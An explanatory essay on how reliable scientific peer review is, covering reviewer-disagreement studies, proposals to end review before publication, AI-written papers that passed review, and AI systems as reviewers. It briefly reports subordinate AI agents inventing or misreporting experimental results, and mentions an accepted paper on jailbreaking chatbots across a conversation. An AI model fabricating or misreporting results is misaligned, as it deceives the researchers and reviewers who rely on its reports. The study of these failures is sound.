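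The conference, by then several times larger, repeated the experiment in 2021 with 882 papers. Alina Beygelzimer and her fellow organisers report in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary as the Field Has Grown?* (2023) that the committees disagreed on 23% of them. If the conference had rerun its review process, about half of the accepted papers would have been different. The process was already fairly arbitrary in the first experiment and had not become noticeably more so.

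Neither experiment measured how many errors the committees missed, because nobody knew which papers contained errors. Two committees can disagree without either missing an error. For example, both may see that a paper's method is sound but improves only slightly on earlier work, and only one thinks it is worth publishing. Committees can also agree and be wrong, as when both accept a paper without noticing that its test score is excellent because its program was trained on the test questions. More reviewers or a longer discussion might settle the disagreement, but to find the error, someone needs to look at the training data.

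Some disagreement about merit may be healthy. In *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (2021), Cortes and Lawrence revisited the 2014 papers and estimated that about half the variation in reviewers' quality scores was subjective. The scores were unrelated to later citations among accepted papers, but among rejected papers, many of which appeared elsewhere, higher scores went with more citations. Cortes and Lawrence concluded that the reviewers had been good at identifying poor papers and bad at identifying good ones. They still warned against trying to remove subjective judgement altogether. Citations are an imperfect measure of quality, since a wrong paper can be cited often.

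Reviewers disagree about whether a paper is sound, not just about how important it is. *The Social Structure of Consensus in Scientific Review* (Teplitskiy, Acuna and colleagues, 2018) examined the reviews of 7,981 neuroscience manuscripts submitted to *PLOS ONE*, a journal that tells its reviewers to ignore importance and judge only scientific validity. On a scale where 0 means no agreement beyond chance and 1 means perfect agreement, the reviewers scored 0.19, which is at the low end of the range for journals that also ask about importance. Reviewers also gave higher scores to authors who were closer to them in the co-authorship network, by about 0.11 points on a four-point scale for each step closer.

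Favouritism would not explain all of this, since even a co-author of a co-author was more generous than a stranger, despite having little to gain. Teplitskiy and colleagues think that researchers who are close in the network tend to belong to the same school of thought and accept the same methods. If so, some reviewers disagree about validity because they disagree about what counts as a sound method, and neither has necessarily been careless. Greiffenhagen found that referees in mathematics may similarly disagree about whether a gap in an argument is large enough to stop it from being a proof. Teplitskiy and colleagues had no independent measure of whether the manuscripts were right, so their study cannot show which reviewers judged them better.

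### The case for ending review before publication

If reviewers miss most serious errors and cannot agree on which papers deserve publication, journals may have little reason to make authors wait for them. Drummond Rennie, a deputy editor of the medical journal *JAMA*, said that "if peer review was a drug it would never be allowed onto the market", according to *Keep calm and carry on*, an essay on academic publishing. *Is Peer Review a Good Idea?* (2021), by the philosophers Remco Heesen and Liam Kofi Bright, argues that authors should publish their papers as soon as they think them ready, without waiting for peer review. Other researchers would then assess the papers in public, and journals could still select the best.

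Heesen and Bright argue that abolishing prepublication peer review would bring clear benefits, such as faster sharing of results and less time spent on refereeing. They find that its other effects would be neutral or too uncertain to count. They conclude that, on present evidence, abolition *weakly dominates* the current system, meaning it is better in some respects and worse in none. One confirmed harm would refute this claim, though abolition might still be better on balance. Darrell Rowbottom disputed their conclusion in the reply *Peer Review May Not Be Such a Bad Idea* (2022).

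The argument from speed is the easiest to accept, but some fields have little more speed to gain. Mathematicians, physicists and computer scientists already post preprints and have kept peer review. In fields where researchers do not post preprints, journals could get most of the benefit by encouraging them.

Sullivan cites an estimate that reviewers spend 15,000 person-years on peer review every year. How much of this time researchers would save by ending review before publication depends on what readers do instead. Suppose a referee spends two days on a paper and finds a gap that the author then repairs. If the paper had been published with the gap and ten readers had each lost half a day to it, the field would have lost five days to save two. If nobody reads the paper, the referee's two days are wasted. Ending review before publication would save time on papers that few people read, but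 might well lose time on those that many people use.

The most important premise in Heesen and Bright's case for abolishing peer review is that doing so would not harm quality. The planted-error experiments give this some support, since reviewers missed two thirds of the serious errors. But reviewers did catch the other third, and the NeurIPS results suggest that they can recognise weak papers. There is hardly any good evidence on how peer review affects the published literature as a whole, and researchers who have looked for it have mostly reported that the effects are uncertain. That does not show that review has no effect. Whether one sides with Heesen and Bright therefore depends a good deal on whether the burden of proof falls on those who want to abolish review or those who want to keep it.

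Review may also improve papers before any reviewer sees them, because authors know that someone will read them critically. None of the experiments could measure this. *Preventing the Collapse of Peer Review Requires Verification-First AI* (You, Cao and Gurevych, 2026) offers a simple model of how it might work. Reviewers properly check a paper with probability q, and otherwise judge it by signs such as polish or apparent technical depth. Authors divide their effort between doing sound work and improving these signs. As q falls, improving the signs is rewarded more, and authors shift their effort towards it. If it is rewarded more than even the first hour of sound work, a purely self-interested author does no sound work at all. This extreme case is unlikely, because real authors have other motives, including a wish to be right. But authors plausibly do put less effort into sound work when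 proper checks are rarer, and this would be a harm of abolishing peer review if abolition made those checks rarer.

Heesen and Bright would reply that abolition could make checks more common, because anyone could review a published paper. They develop this idea with Marcus Arvan in *Jury Theorems for Peer Review* (2022), using Condorcet's jury theorem. Under this theorem, a majority vote becomes more reliable as the group grows, provided that each member judges independently and is more likely than not to be right. If each reviewer is right 60% of the time, a majority vote is right 65% of the time with three reviewers and 75% with 11. Arvan, Bright and Heesen expect open review to attract more reviewers per paper than journals can recruit.

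This is surely true for celebrated results, but it seems optimistic for the average paper, because there would be no editor to ask anyone to read it, and the theorem doesn't help when a paper has no reviewers. The theorem also helps less with hard errors. If each reader has only a 5% chance of spotting a flaw, a majority will almost certainly judge the paper sound, and adding more voters makes this even more likely. In that case, it helps to have one reader who finds the flaw and can convince the rest.

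If journals abolished peer review before publication, journalists, civil servants and other outsiders who cannot judge a paper themselves would also lose one of the few signals they can use. Heesen and Bright discuss this worry and doubt that review currently gives outsiders much of a guarantee. They are right that it is no guarantee, but a replacement signal would take time to establish. On the whole, the evidence supports posting papers early and reviewing them more openly, but not the stronger claim that nothing would be lost by ending review before publication.

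### Who finds which errors

The evidence suggests that authors, reviewers and later users share the work of checking a paper. Authors are responsible for the whole paper, while reviewers check the parts where they expect errors. Nearly all of Greiffenhagen's interviewees said that the author is mainly responsible for correctness, and that the referee should make sure the paper is likely to be right. People who later use the result find many of the remaining errors, because a wrong lemma or a faulty method tends to cause problems when someone builds on it.

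Later users of a result can take a long time to find an error in it. Alfred Kempe published a proof of the four-colour theorem in 1879, and Percy Heawood showed that it was flawed 11 years later. Journals today usually correct mistakes sooner, once someone has pointed them out. Margalida and Colomer (2016), in *Improving the peer-review process and editorial quality*, studied corrections in three leading journals between 1993 and 2014 and found that they appeared after an average of 136 days in *Science* and more than 230 in *Nature* and *PNAS*. The share of papers with corrections rose over the period, which could mean that authors made more mistakes or that readers got better at noticing them. Many of the corrections concerned matters such as figures, authors' details or references, and the data exclude errors that nobody has found.

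Greiffenhagen's interviewees were confident that the community would eventually discover the mistakes in *important* papers. An error in a theorem that nobody uses can go unnoticed indefinitely. In 1935 Maurice Lecat published a list of the 500 errors he could identify, made by 330 mathematicians.

Mathematicians who want to build on a result they have not checked themselves often wait until several experts say they have checked the proof. *The role of testimony in mathematics* (2020) argues that this is reasonable, because experts with different backgrounds validate a proof in different ways, and each additional expert makes an undetected error less likely. Even a group of experts cannot always validate a proof, as the referees of Thomas Hales's proof of the Kepler conjecture found.

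The system also depends on how many papers reviewers have to deal with. In the model by You and colleagues, the correlation between a paper's score and its true value is

1 / √(1 + (1 − q)² r),

where q is again the chance of a proper check, and r is the variance of the error in reviewers' superficial judgements divided by the variance in the papers' true value. Suppose reviewers have time to check a third of all papers, and r is 4. The correlation is then 0.6. If submissions double and reviewing time stays the same, q falls to a sixth and the correlation to 0.51.

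These numbers are only illustrative, and the formula is a little generous. It gives every paper a mix of proper and superficial judgement, but in the model as described, some papers are checked properly and the rest are not checked at all. If the formula is changed to match that description, (1 − q)² becomes 1 − q, and the correlation starts at 0.52 and falls to 0.48. This drop is smaller because more of the judgement was already superficial.

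People wrote every paper in the studies and experiments described here, including the ones with planted errors, and referees have developed their habits by reviewing such papers. They know which steps human authors tend to get wrong, they can look at an author's record, and when they ask about a gap they expect a reply from someone who has thought about it. A referee of an AI-written paper may have none of these to rely on and will need another way to decide which parts to check.

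## AI-generated papers in front of human reviewers

In 2025, papers by AI systems passed peer review at a machine-learning workshop, a leading conference on language processing and a conference created for such papers. One of the companies involved announced that it had built the first "PhD-level agent". How much an acceptance shows depends on how selective the venue was and what people did to the paper before submission.

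### The papers that got in

The Tokyo company Sakana AI built the AI Scientist with university researchers in Britain and Canada. Given a broad topic, the system proposes ideas, searches the literature, writes and runs the code for its experiments, and writes the paper. The team submitted three of the system's papers to a workshop on negative results in deep learning at the 2025 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR). The organisers had agreed to this and told reviewers that some of the 43 submissions might be AI-generated, but not which ones. One of the three papers scored 6, 7 and 6 out of 10, above the average acceptance threshold, and the other two scored below it.

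The team had promised to withdraw any paper that succeeded. Sakana AI's *The AI Scientist Generates its First Peer-Reviewed Scientific Publication* (2025) explains that the organisers therefore skipped the final stage of review, at which they could still have rejected the AI-generated paper. The organisers later said that they would in all likelihood have accepted it, according to the team's own description of the system in *Nature*, *Towards end-to-end automation of AI research* (Lu, Lu and colleagues, 2026). The AI-generated paper remains withdrawn.

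The workshop accepted 70% of submissions, compared with 32% at the main conference. Three typical submissions would have had a 97% chance of at least one acceptance (1 − 0.3³), and about two would have been accepted on average. In Scientific American's *An AI-authored paper just passed peer review. The scientific community isn’t ready*, information scientist Jodi Schneider said a mediocre graduate student could get one in three papers accepted at such a venue.

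The team chose which three papers to submit, though nobody edited them. Its technical report, *The AI Scientist-v2* (2025), says that the system produced about forty ideas. The team picked three, ran each several times and submitted the best manuscript from each. The report compares this to a professor deciding which students' work is ready to send out. It says that the aim was to find out whether the system could write one acceptable paper, not how often it would. That aim is reasonable, but it makes the acceptance weak evidence of how good the system's next paper will be.

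A paper by Zochi, a system built by the company Intology, met a higher standard. It describes a method for getting chatbots to break their safety rules over the course of a conversation. The Association for Computational Linguistics accepted it for the main proceedings of its 2025 conference, ACL, which took 1,700 of more than 8,300 submissions, or about 20% (ACL, 2025, front matter). The senior reviewer gave the paper a final score of 4, which placed it in the top 8.2% of submissions, according to Intology's *Zochi publishes a paper*.

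People did more for Zochi's paper than for the AI Scientist's. They supplied the general topic, made the figures, formatted the citations and fixed small errors. They also verified all the results and code before submitting the paper to ACL, and wrote the replies to its reviewers. An earlier version had already been accepted at an ICLR workshop. The only errors Intology reports are minor writing errors in early drafts. Intology submitted only this paper, which it thought valuable enough to publish, so the acceptance doesn't show how often Zochi's papers would be accepted in general.

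Agents4Science, a virtual conference held in October 2025, required AI to do most of the work. It took papers from any field, except those that relied substantially on laboratory experiments by people. The conference held one round of review, and authors could not reply. AI reviewers scored the papers first, and human experts read only the 79 that scored highest. The conference accepted 48 of 314 submissions, or 15%, according to Science News' *A conference just tested AI agents’ ability to do science* (2025).

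Even there, people often supplied the ideas. By the authors' own account, AI did more than half of the hypothesis generation in only 57% of submissions, though it played a large part in writing about 90% of the papers. The organisers published the rejected papers along with the accepted ones, and Agents4Science's *Paper Submissions* (2025) gives each paper's review scores and a score for how autonomously the AI worked. Outsiders can therefore study both groups, and they have reason to look closely because AI systems can report effects that aren't real, a risk raised in Smithsonian magazine's *A New Conference Presented Scientific Papers Written and Reviewed by AI*.

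### What the workshop reviewers missed

The AI Scientist's accepted paper used arithmetic expressions to test whether changing how a neural network is trained would help it handle new combinations of familiar parts. The paper reported that the change did not help. When the team later read the code, they found that about 57% of the data overlapped between the training set and the test set. A test set is supposed to contain examples that the network has not seen, so the test was a poor measure of how well the network handled new combinations.

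No reviewer could have found this error in the manuscript, but other errors were visible there. One caption misinterpreted a measure of error, and one figure showed a model clearly outperforming another when the text claimed otherwise. The paper also credited the LSTM, a well-known type of network, to a 2016 textbook rather than the two researchers who introduced it in 1997. The two reviews that the team had permission to publish mention none of these errors.

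The reviewers also seem to have misunderstood the method. The change applied to the representations of the input, but the team warned that readers might think it applied to the network's hidden states (its internal memory). The team's summary of the three reviews describes it as acting on the hidden states, and so does one of the published reviews. The reviewer who wrote that review was fairly confident, and the other published reviewer chose a rating that means they quite likely "did not understand central parts of the paper", but both recommended acceptance.

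The team still judged the paper technically sound and a borderline acceptance for a workshop, but concluded that none of the three papers was good enough for the main conference. Workshops exist partly for preliminary work, so the reviewers' leniency was defensible, but it means their scores reflected whether the paper would interest the workshop, and only loosely whether its numbers could be trusted.

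*The Age of AI Agents Demands A New Scientific Paradigm* (Mo, 2026) describes an evaluation that found other hidden faults in two open-source AI research systems: overlap between training and test data, favourable choices of benchmark, misuse of metrics, and selection of results after the fact. The evaluators needed the logs and code to detect these problems, and warned that anyone who read only the finished paper could easily overlook them.

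### Papers graded by people who knew the question

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave an AI agent the central question of each of two papers under submission to NeurIPS, then asked the research teams behind the papers to grade the results as if they were reviewing for the conference. The papers were not yet public, so the agent could not look up the answers. It had six days, $3,000 to spend on the AI model (Claude Opus 4.8), and computing time for experiments.

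The first question was whether a chatbot's personality can be split into separate traits and controlled by adjusting the model's weights. The second was how to raise an alarm when a model that makes predictions from tables of data becomes less accurate on new data. The authors scored the resulting papers 2 (reject) and 1 (strong reject) out of 6, and were confident or certain of their verdicts.

The reviewers had spent months on the same questions, which helped them judge the papers. Viet Nguyen, who reviewed the second paper, knew the neighbouring work well enough to name the earlier studies that it largely repeated. The agent had tested a few signals from inside the model, found that none worked and concluded that no such signal could. Nguyen, who knew how much remained untried, called this "a huge leap". According to the logs, the agent considered six approaches and discarded them all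 within fourteen hours. Someone who read only the paper would have seen a negative result backed by many experiments, and might not have guessed how early the agent gave up. David Africa, who reviewed the first paper, noticed that the personality traits looked hand-picked and that one measure might be circular.

An ordinary reviewer might have caught much of this. An AI reviewer that saw only the finished papers raised many of the same objections, but it listed them among minor complaints as if they mattered equally, whereas the original authors could tell which faults were fatal. Both papers also ran over the page limit, so NeurIPS would have rejected them without review. The experiment therefore doesn't show that ordinary reviewers would have been fooled.

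Two papers are a very small sample, and the authors knew that an AI system had written them. They may also have preferred their own approach to the question. Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge that some members of the core team are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself without human help. However, they published the reviews and reran the second question with another company's model, GPT-5.6 Sol, which failed in much the same ways. They plan to repeat the test with stronger models.

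The agents did all the engineering without help, and the team found no sign that they had hidden or misrepresented experiments to make a result look better. On five occasions a subordinate agent invented or misreported a result, and the main agent caught it each time. The papers failed because the agents judged poorly what to test and when to start again, and a reviewer needs to know the subject to notice that.

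These rejections don't contradict the acceptances. Sakana AI submitted the best of many runs to a lenient venue, and Intology checked its paper by hand. Kirgis and colleagues had the papers from both their main runs graded against the standard of a leading conference. They point out that a developer who uses ordinary blind review can submit many papers and announce only the successes. If a system's papers each have a 20% chance of acceptance, a developer who submits ten has an 89% chance of at least one acceptance.

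### When most submissions are unsound

Acceptance is also weaker evidence that a paper is sound when a larger share of submissions is unsound, even if reviewers are as accurate as before. Suppose reviewers accept 90% of sound papers and 20% of unsound ones. If half of 1,000 submissions are sound, reviewers accept 450 sound papers and 100 unsound ones, so 82% of the accepted papers are sound.

Now suppose that only one submission in ten is sound. Reviewers accept 90 of the 100 sound papers and 180 of the 900 unsound ones. Only 33% of the accepted papers are sound (90 of 270), even though reviewers are as careful as before. To get back to 82%, they would have to accept only about 2% of unsound papers instead of 20%, which the planted-error experiments suggest is unlikely.

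A conference could move from the first situation to the second while accepting just as many sound papers. If it receives 500 sound papers every year, and the number of unsound ones rises from 500 to 4,500, it still accepts the same 450 sound papers but now accepts 900 unsound ones with them. In practice reviewers would do worse, because they would have five times as many papers to read. A conference with a fixed number of places would also have to reject some of those 450 sound papers.

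These percentages are invented, and nobody knows the real share of sound papers at any venue. But submissions are growing. Major machine-learning conferences now receive tens of thousands, according to Mo, and an expert quoted by Science Media Centre Spain (2025) described "another massive increase" at AAAI-26, a large AI conference. Some of this growth must come from more people entering the field, and a paper written with AI isn't necessarily unsound.

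Invented references are a more direct sign of unchecked AI use, because an author who looked up the cited work would have found that it did not exist. Nearly 300 peer-reviewed papers published at ACL and two related conferences in 2024 and 2025 contain at least one. Most appeared in 2025, and half at the most recent of the conferences. A false reference may not affect a paper's main result, but it suggests that neither the authors nor the reviewers checked that part of the paper, and perhaps not other parts either.

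### Cheap to produce, expensive to check

Writing a plausible paper used to take expertise and months of work, which discouraged people from submitting papers they did not believe in. Ma (2026) argues in *Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs* that this effort acted as a rough filter, and that AI has removed much of it without making papers correspondingly easier to check. The AI Scientist can produce a passable workshop paper in about 15 hours for around $140, according to Scientific American. If three reviewers each spend four hours on it without looking at the code, and their time is worth $50 an hour, the review costs $600.

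An author writes a paper once, but every reader who wants to check its argument has to work through it separately. Ma thinks prose makes this harder because the author has to compress a web of claims, evidence and assumptions into a line of text, and each reader has to rebuild the web.

You and your colleagues define *verification pressure* as the number of claims arriving, multiplied by the effort a decisive check takes, and divided by the checking capacity available. When it exceeds 1, claims arrive faster than people can check them. If 300 papers arrive each month, each takes ten hours to check, and reviewers have 1,500 hours in total, the pressure is 2 and at most half of the papers can be properly checked. You add that a venue's prestige reflects how well it coped in the past, when the pressure may have been lower.

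You et al. calculate the effective time for a decisive check by dividing the hours a check takes by how conclusive the evidence is, on a scale from 0 to 1. A proof that takes 100 hours to read but settles the question has an effective time of 100 hours. A simulation that takes 20 hours to check but settles only a tenth of the question, because it may not match reality, has an effective time of 200 hours.

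Ma's argument is strongest for work of this second kind. For other work, checking is getting easier too. Kirgis and colleagues note that AI agents have become much better at reproducing published computational research over the past two years, though a successful rerun of the AI Scientist's work would also reproduce the fault in its data. Ma doubts that better AI alone can solve the problem. People who care more about publishing than being right can keep using cheap, unreliable systems even when good ones exist, and better checking methods still have to be applied to each paper separately.

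### New rules and proposed remedies

Venues have begun to restrict submissions. In October 2025, arXiv's computer-science section stopped accepting survey articles that had not passed peer review, because AI had made papers without new results fast and easy to write. The rule depends on journals and conferences having time to do the filtering that arXiv has passed on to them.

ICLR's main conference does not allow papers written purely by AI, and authors who use AI have to say how. This comes from Yanan Sui, a senior workshop chair for ICLR 2026, who told Scientific American that venues usually have no reliable way to detect AI-generated work. The rule therefore mostly binds authors who are honest. Sakana AI asked permission and withdrew its paper, but a less scrupulous author could have submitted the same paper and said nothing. *Nature* and *Science* have issued guidelines on the use of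 AI in research, but according to Mo no major journal requires authors to hand over the logs of what an AI system did. (Whether a journal may list a system as an author is a separate matter.)

Ma proposes that authors publish a *blueprint* alongside the paper. This file lists each claim, piece of evidence, assumption and definition separately, and records which of them support or contradict which others. A reviewer could then examine one link at a time, or several people could divide the links among themselves. The idea comes from mathematicians who divide a long proof in this way before writing it in Lean. Lean can check the proof, but outside mathematics no program can certify that a piece of evidence supports a claim. An AI system could also fill in a blueprint as fluently as it writes a paper. In the AI Scientist's case, the blueprint might have listed a test on unseen data as support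 for the conclusion, and someone would still have had to look at the data to check this.

Automatic logs are harder to fake, provided that the author cannot edit them. Mo wants research tools to record every prompt, output and decision as the work proceeds. No person could read all of this, so programs would run basic checks on everything, and people would inspect random samples and anything the programs had flagged. The most important claims would get a full review. Such logs would have shown reviewers how many runs the AI Scientist's accepted paper was chosen from. But they take up storage and can expose private data in fields such as medicine.

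Venues could also limit how many papers each author submits. Sakana AI and the workshop's organisers agreed on three to avoid overburdening the reviewers, and Intology gave a similar reason for submitting only one. A formal limit would mainly restrain people who submit under their own names, because a paper mill (a business that sells authorship of papers) can spread its output over hundreds of customers.

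A submission fee would restore some of the deterrent that AI removed by making papers easier to produce, and it would fall hardest on bad papers because they need more attempts. With the acceptance rates used above, a sound paper needs 1.1 submissions on average before a venue accepts it, and an unsound one needs five. A $200 fee would therefore come to about $220 for the sound paper and $1,000 for the unsound one. Without a fee or a limit, someone with an unsound paper can keep submitting it, and has a 67% chance of acceptance within five attempts if each set of reviewers judges independently. But $200 is a lot for a student or a researcher without a grant, and very little for a company that wants a result to announce. Refunding the fee for any paper that reviewers consider a serious attempt, even if they reject it, would remove some of the unfairness. Of these remedies, logs and code seem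 the most useful because they give reviewers something to check, while limits and fees only give them more time.

### Whether acceptance validates a result

Passing peer review is evidence for an AI-generated result. With the figures above, acceptance multiplies the odds that a paper is sound by 4.5 (90% divided by 20%), whoever wrote it. A paper with even odds of being sound before review has odds of 4.5 to 1 after acceptance, but one that started at 1 to 9 reaches only 1 to 2 and is still more likely to be unsound than sound.

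The claim that acceptance validates a result holds only if the result was reasonably likely to be correct before review. Outsiders seldom know how likely that was for a paper by an AI system, because they would need the system's full record, including its failures. The AI Scientist's paper is a counterexample to the strong form of the claim, because reviewers approved it although its central test was compromised.

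People who are optimistic about AI research can reply that papers by people have all the same problems. Reviewers missed most of the errors planted in medical papers, and human researchers also let training data leak into their test sets. On this view, a reader who accepts a human paper because it passed peer review has no reason to reject an AI-generated one from the same venue.

The reply is right about peer review, but readers of a human paper usually also rely on an author who has a reputation to lose and whom colleagues can question. People can question an AI system too, but Mo warns that its answers may not describe how it reached the result.

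These supports can fail for people too. A paper mill's customer may be unable to answer any questions about the paper that carries his name. Who wrote a paper matters less than whether somebody who understands it checked it before submission and will answer for it. By that standard, Zochi's ACL paper is closer to an ordinary human paper than to the AI Scientist's, even though an AI system did most of the research.

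The reply also gives venues a reason to ask more of all authors. Reviewers who cannot detect a fault in the data by reading an AI-generated manuscript would also miss it in a graduate student's. With access to both datasets, they could have found the 57% overlap in seconds using a script of a few lines.

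## AI systems as reviewers and the independence of checks

A conference can now get an AI system to review a paper for less than a dollar, so it could order ten AI reviews of every submission, even if it struggles to find four human reviewers for each. The more often AI systems miss the same errors, the fewer errors ten AI reviews would catch beyond those caught by one.

### When a second check helps

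Two checks are *independent* with respect to an error if learning that one of them missed it does not change the chance that the other missed it too. Two referees who work separately may still overlook the same flaw because they learned their methods from the same textbook.

Suppose that each of two reviewers misses an error with probability p, and that their misses have correlation r. A correlation of 0 means that the misses are unrelated, and 1 means that the reviewers always miss the same errors. The probability that both miss the error is

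p² + r·p(1 − p).

The first term is the probability that two independent reviewers both miss an error. The second is the covariance of their misses, which is r times the variance of one reviewer's misses, p(1 − p). If p is 0.3, both reviewers miss 9% of errors when r is 0 and 21.6% when r is 0.6. One reviewer alone would miss 30%, so adding a second reduces misses by 21 percentage points when r is 0 but only 8.4 when r is 0.6. In general, the benefit of a second reviewer is 1 − r times the benefit of an independent one.

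Reviewers' misses can be correlated even if nothing connects the reviewers, because some errors are harder to spot than others. If two reviewers each find 55% of the easy errors in a paper and 5% of the hard ones, and the paper contains equal numbers of both, their misses have a correlation of about 0.3.

Goldman made a similar point about experts in 2001, when he asked whether a layperson should side with the view that more experts hold. He imagined a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes. Their agreement adds no evidence, however many followers there are, because they would agree with him whether he was right or wrong. A second expert's agreement adds evidence only if she is more likely to agree with the first expert when he is right than when he is wrong. She need not be fully independent of him, and may even have studied under him, provided that she would sometimes notice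 his mistakes.

A second reviewer adds less evidence if she tends to miss the same errors as the first. Suppose that reviewers never raise a false alarm, and that each misses 30% of errors. One clean report then multiplies the odds that a paper is free of a given error by about 3.3 (1 / 0.3), and two clean reports from independent reviewers multiply them by about 11. If the correlation between the reviewers' misses (r) is 0.6, the second reviewer misses 72% of the errors that the first one missed, and the two reports multiply the odds by only about 4.6.

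### How often AI systems miss the same errors

Repeated reviews by one AI model differ a little but are far from independent. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave them to general-purpose models and two commercial review tools. Running the same model three times found no additional errors. *Beyond Imitation* (2026), by contrast, reports that its review system got better at detecting contradictions with each extra review up to six, and that the second review usually helped most. Litvak did not vary the settings that control how much a model's answers differ between runs, which may explain some of the difference between the two results.

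Combining different systems on Litvak's leaderboard helped much more. The best single system found 71 errors, and all eleven together found 93. If their misses had been independent, all eleven would have missed only about one error in 6,500, but they all missed the same seven. All seven were omissions, such as a deleted statement that the researchers had reported all their measures.

Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026) measured the correlation most directly in *Auditing AI peer reviewers*. They planted 357 errors in 30 recent preprints, half in astrophysics and half in machine learning. They compared six AI reviewers on the astrophysics papers and found correlations between 0.2 and 0.54. The correlation is the same whether it is calculated from detections or from misses. If two reviewers miss errors at the same rate, then at these correlations the second would provide between 46% and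 80% of the benefit of an independent one. Two of the six reviewers each combined the findings of three models, so not all of these figures are for pairs of single systems.

In other tasks, AI systems' errors are more strongly correlated. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by three older models on 568 questions. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters in earlier work. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) found a correlation of 0.59 between different models' errors in rough numerical estimates. At that correlation, averaging 30 answers reduces error about as much as averaging 1.65 independent ones. These correlations measure how much numerical answers err in the same direction, so they cannot replace r in the formula for missed errors.

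How the answers are combined also matters. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions in a test of Colombian law, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model had the right answer. If a conference asks several AI systems to vote on whether a paper is sound, the majority could likewise outvote the one that found the flaw. The conference would do better to collect all their objections and have someone check them, as long as the list isn't too long.

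Human reviewers seem to vary more in their criticisms than AI reviewers do. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), 45 scientists examined reviews of papers from *Nature* and its sister journals. Two AI reviewers made the same criticism of the same part of a paper about 21% of the time, compared with about 3% for two human reviewers. Replacing one human reviewer with an AI reviewer made the panel's reviews only slightly less varied. If AI reviewers had replaced all three humans, they would have commented on most of the same parts of the paper but made only about half of the same specific criticisms. The study measured variety in what reviewers wrote, not in what they missed, but it suggests that an AI reviewer is more useful alongside people than alongside two other AI reviewers.

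### When the author is an AI system too

An AI author may already have checked its paper, so the errors that reach a reviewer are the ones the author missed. If the author and the reviewer each miss 30% of all errors, and the correlation between their misses is 0.6, the reviewer will miss 72% of the remaining errors.

Choosing a reviewer model from another company or model family may help, but the different origin is not good evidence that its checks are independent. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found substantially higher correlations between models from the same developer or with the same underlying architecture, which supports choosing a reviewer from another company. However, *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) studied models that judge other models' answers, and found those from different providers about as correlated as those from the same one. The study of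 numerical estimates also could not distinguish models of the same family from others. None of these studies tested reviewers of whole papers.

A reviewer can also be too willing to accept a familiar mistake. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that a model more readily adopts another system's wrong answer if the answer resembles the model's own errors. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) cites earlier work in which one AI agent wrote code for computer chips and a second revised it. The second agent let the first one's errors through, which the researchers blamed on the agents' shared training.

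Using a different method of checking is probably a more reliable way to get an independent check than using a model from a different company. In the test by Zubeldia and colleagues, only their own system, Skepthical, was required to download and read the works that a paper cited. It found 47% of the false citations in the astrophysics papers, and no other system found more than 27%. The coding agent Claude Code could have downloaded the same works but never did. Skepthical had no advantage on machine learning papers, apparently because the other models had already learned that literature in training. Rerunning an experiment's code also provides evidence that a second reading of the paper cannot. Similarly, a second proof checker, written separately, guards against faults in the first.

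### Two conference trials

ICLR used AI to improve human reviews for its 2025 conference. In *Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?*, Thakkar, Yuksekgonul and colleagues (2025) tested this in a randomised trial covering 44,831 reviews. They randomly assigned each paper to have none, half or all of its reviews selected for feedback. About an hour after a reviewer submitted a selected review, an AI system privately sent them suggestions about vague criticisms, apparent misunderstandings and unprofessional remarks. For instance, when one reviewer asked how a method performed on the Llama model, the system pointed to a table in the paper that seemed to give the answer. The reviewer then asked about a newer version of Llama.

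Reviewers revised 26.6% of the reviews that received feedback, compared with 9.4% in the control group. Two researchers compared 100 revised reviews with the originals without knowing which was which, and preferred the revision 89% of the time. The team had chosen these 100 from reviews where the reviewer adopted most of the suggestions, so the figure does not describe the average review. Papers with at least one review selected for feedback had an acceptance rate of 32.3%, against 30.8% for papers with none, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Nobody measured whether the reviewers caught more errors. The system was designed to improve points a reviewer had already made and did not suggest new ones.

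The AAAI conference went further for its 2026 meeting, giving all 22,977 papers that entered full review one clearly labelled AI review in addition to the human ones (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026, *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale*). The system examined each paper in five stages, with tools for running code and searching the web, then criticised and revised its own draft. It gave no score or recommendation. Generating all the reviews took less than a day.

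In a voluntary survey with 5,834 responses, respondents rated AI reviews higher than human reviews on six of nine criteria. The largest gap was 0.67 points, on a scale from −2 to 2, for identifying technical errors. But respondents also thought AI reviews were more likely to make technical errors and to dwell on minor issues. Among reviewers and senior committee members, 47% agreed that the AI review had raised concerns a person would have struggled to find, and 49% agreed that it had missed points a person would probably have caught. Only 14% said it had changed their view of the paper.

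These are opinions from people who knew which review came from an AI system. Authors may also have judged the AI review more favorably because it could not recommend rejection. Since every paper received an AI review, the pilot cannot show whether the conference would have made different decisions without AI reviews.

### Planted errors and real ones

Biswas and colleagues also tested the system on 783 errors planted in papers from the previous year's conference. It found 63.9% of them, while a model given a single instruction to review the paper found 42.9%. The system did best on errors of correctness (76%) and worst on errors concerning the work's significance (45%). The stage devoted to significance found 53% of the significance errors, but the final review left some of them out.

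| Study | Papers | Errors planted | Best result | Weakest result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biswas and colleagues | AI conference papers | 783 | 63.9% | 42.9% |
| Zubeldia and colleagues | Astrophysics preprints | 177 | 70.6% | 1.1% |
| Zubeldia and colleagues | Machine-learning preprints | 180 | 81.1% | 1.7% |
| Litvak | Psychology papers | 100 | 71% | 30% |

The best systems found a much larger share of errors than the medical reviewers in earlier experiments, who found about a third at most. This comparison is rough because the papers and errors were different, and it depends heavily on which AI system does the reviewing. When Zubeldia and colleagues used a one-sentence prompt to request a referee report from three leading models, GPT-5.5 found 60.5% of the astrophysics errors, Claude Opus 4.7 found 36.7% and Gemini 3.1 Pro found 11.9%. Detailed instructions raised Gemini's figure to 37.3%.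 Newer models have since appeared, but readers who are told only that an AI system checked a paper still learn very little about how well it was checked.

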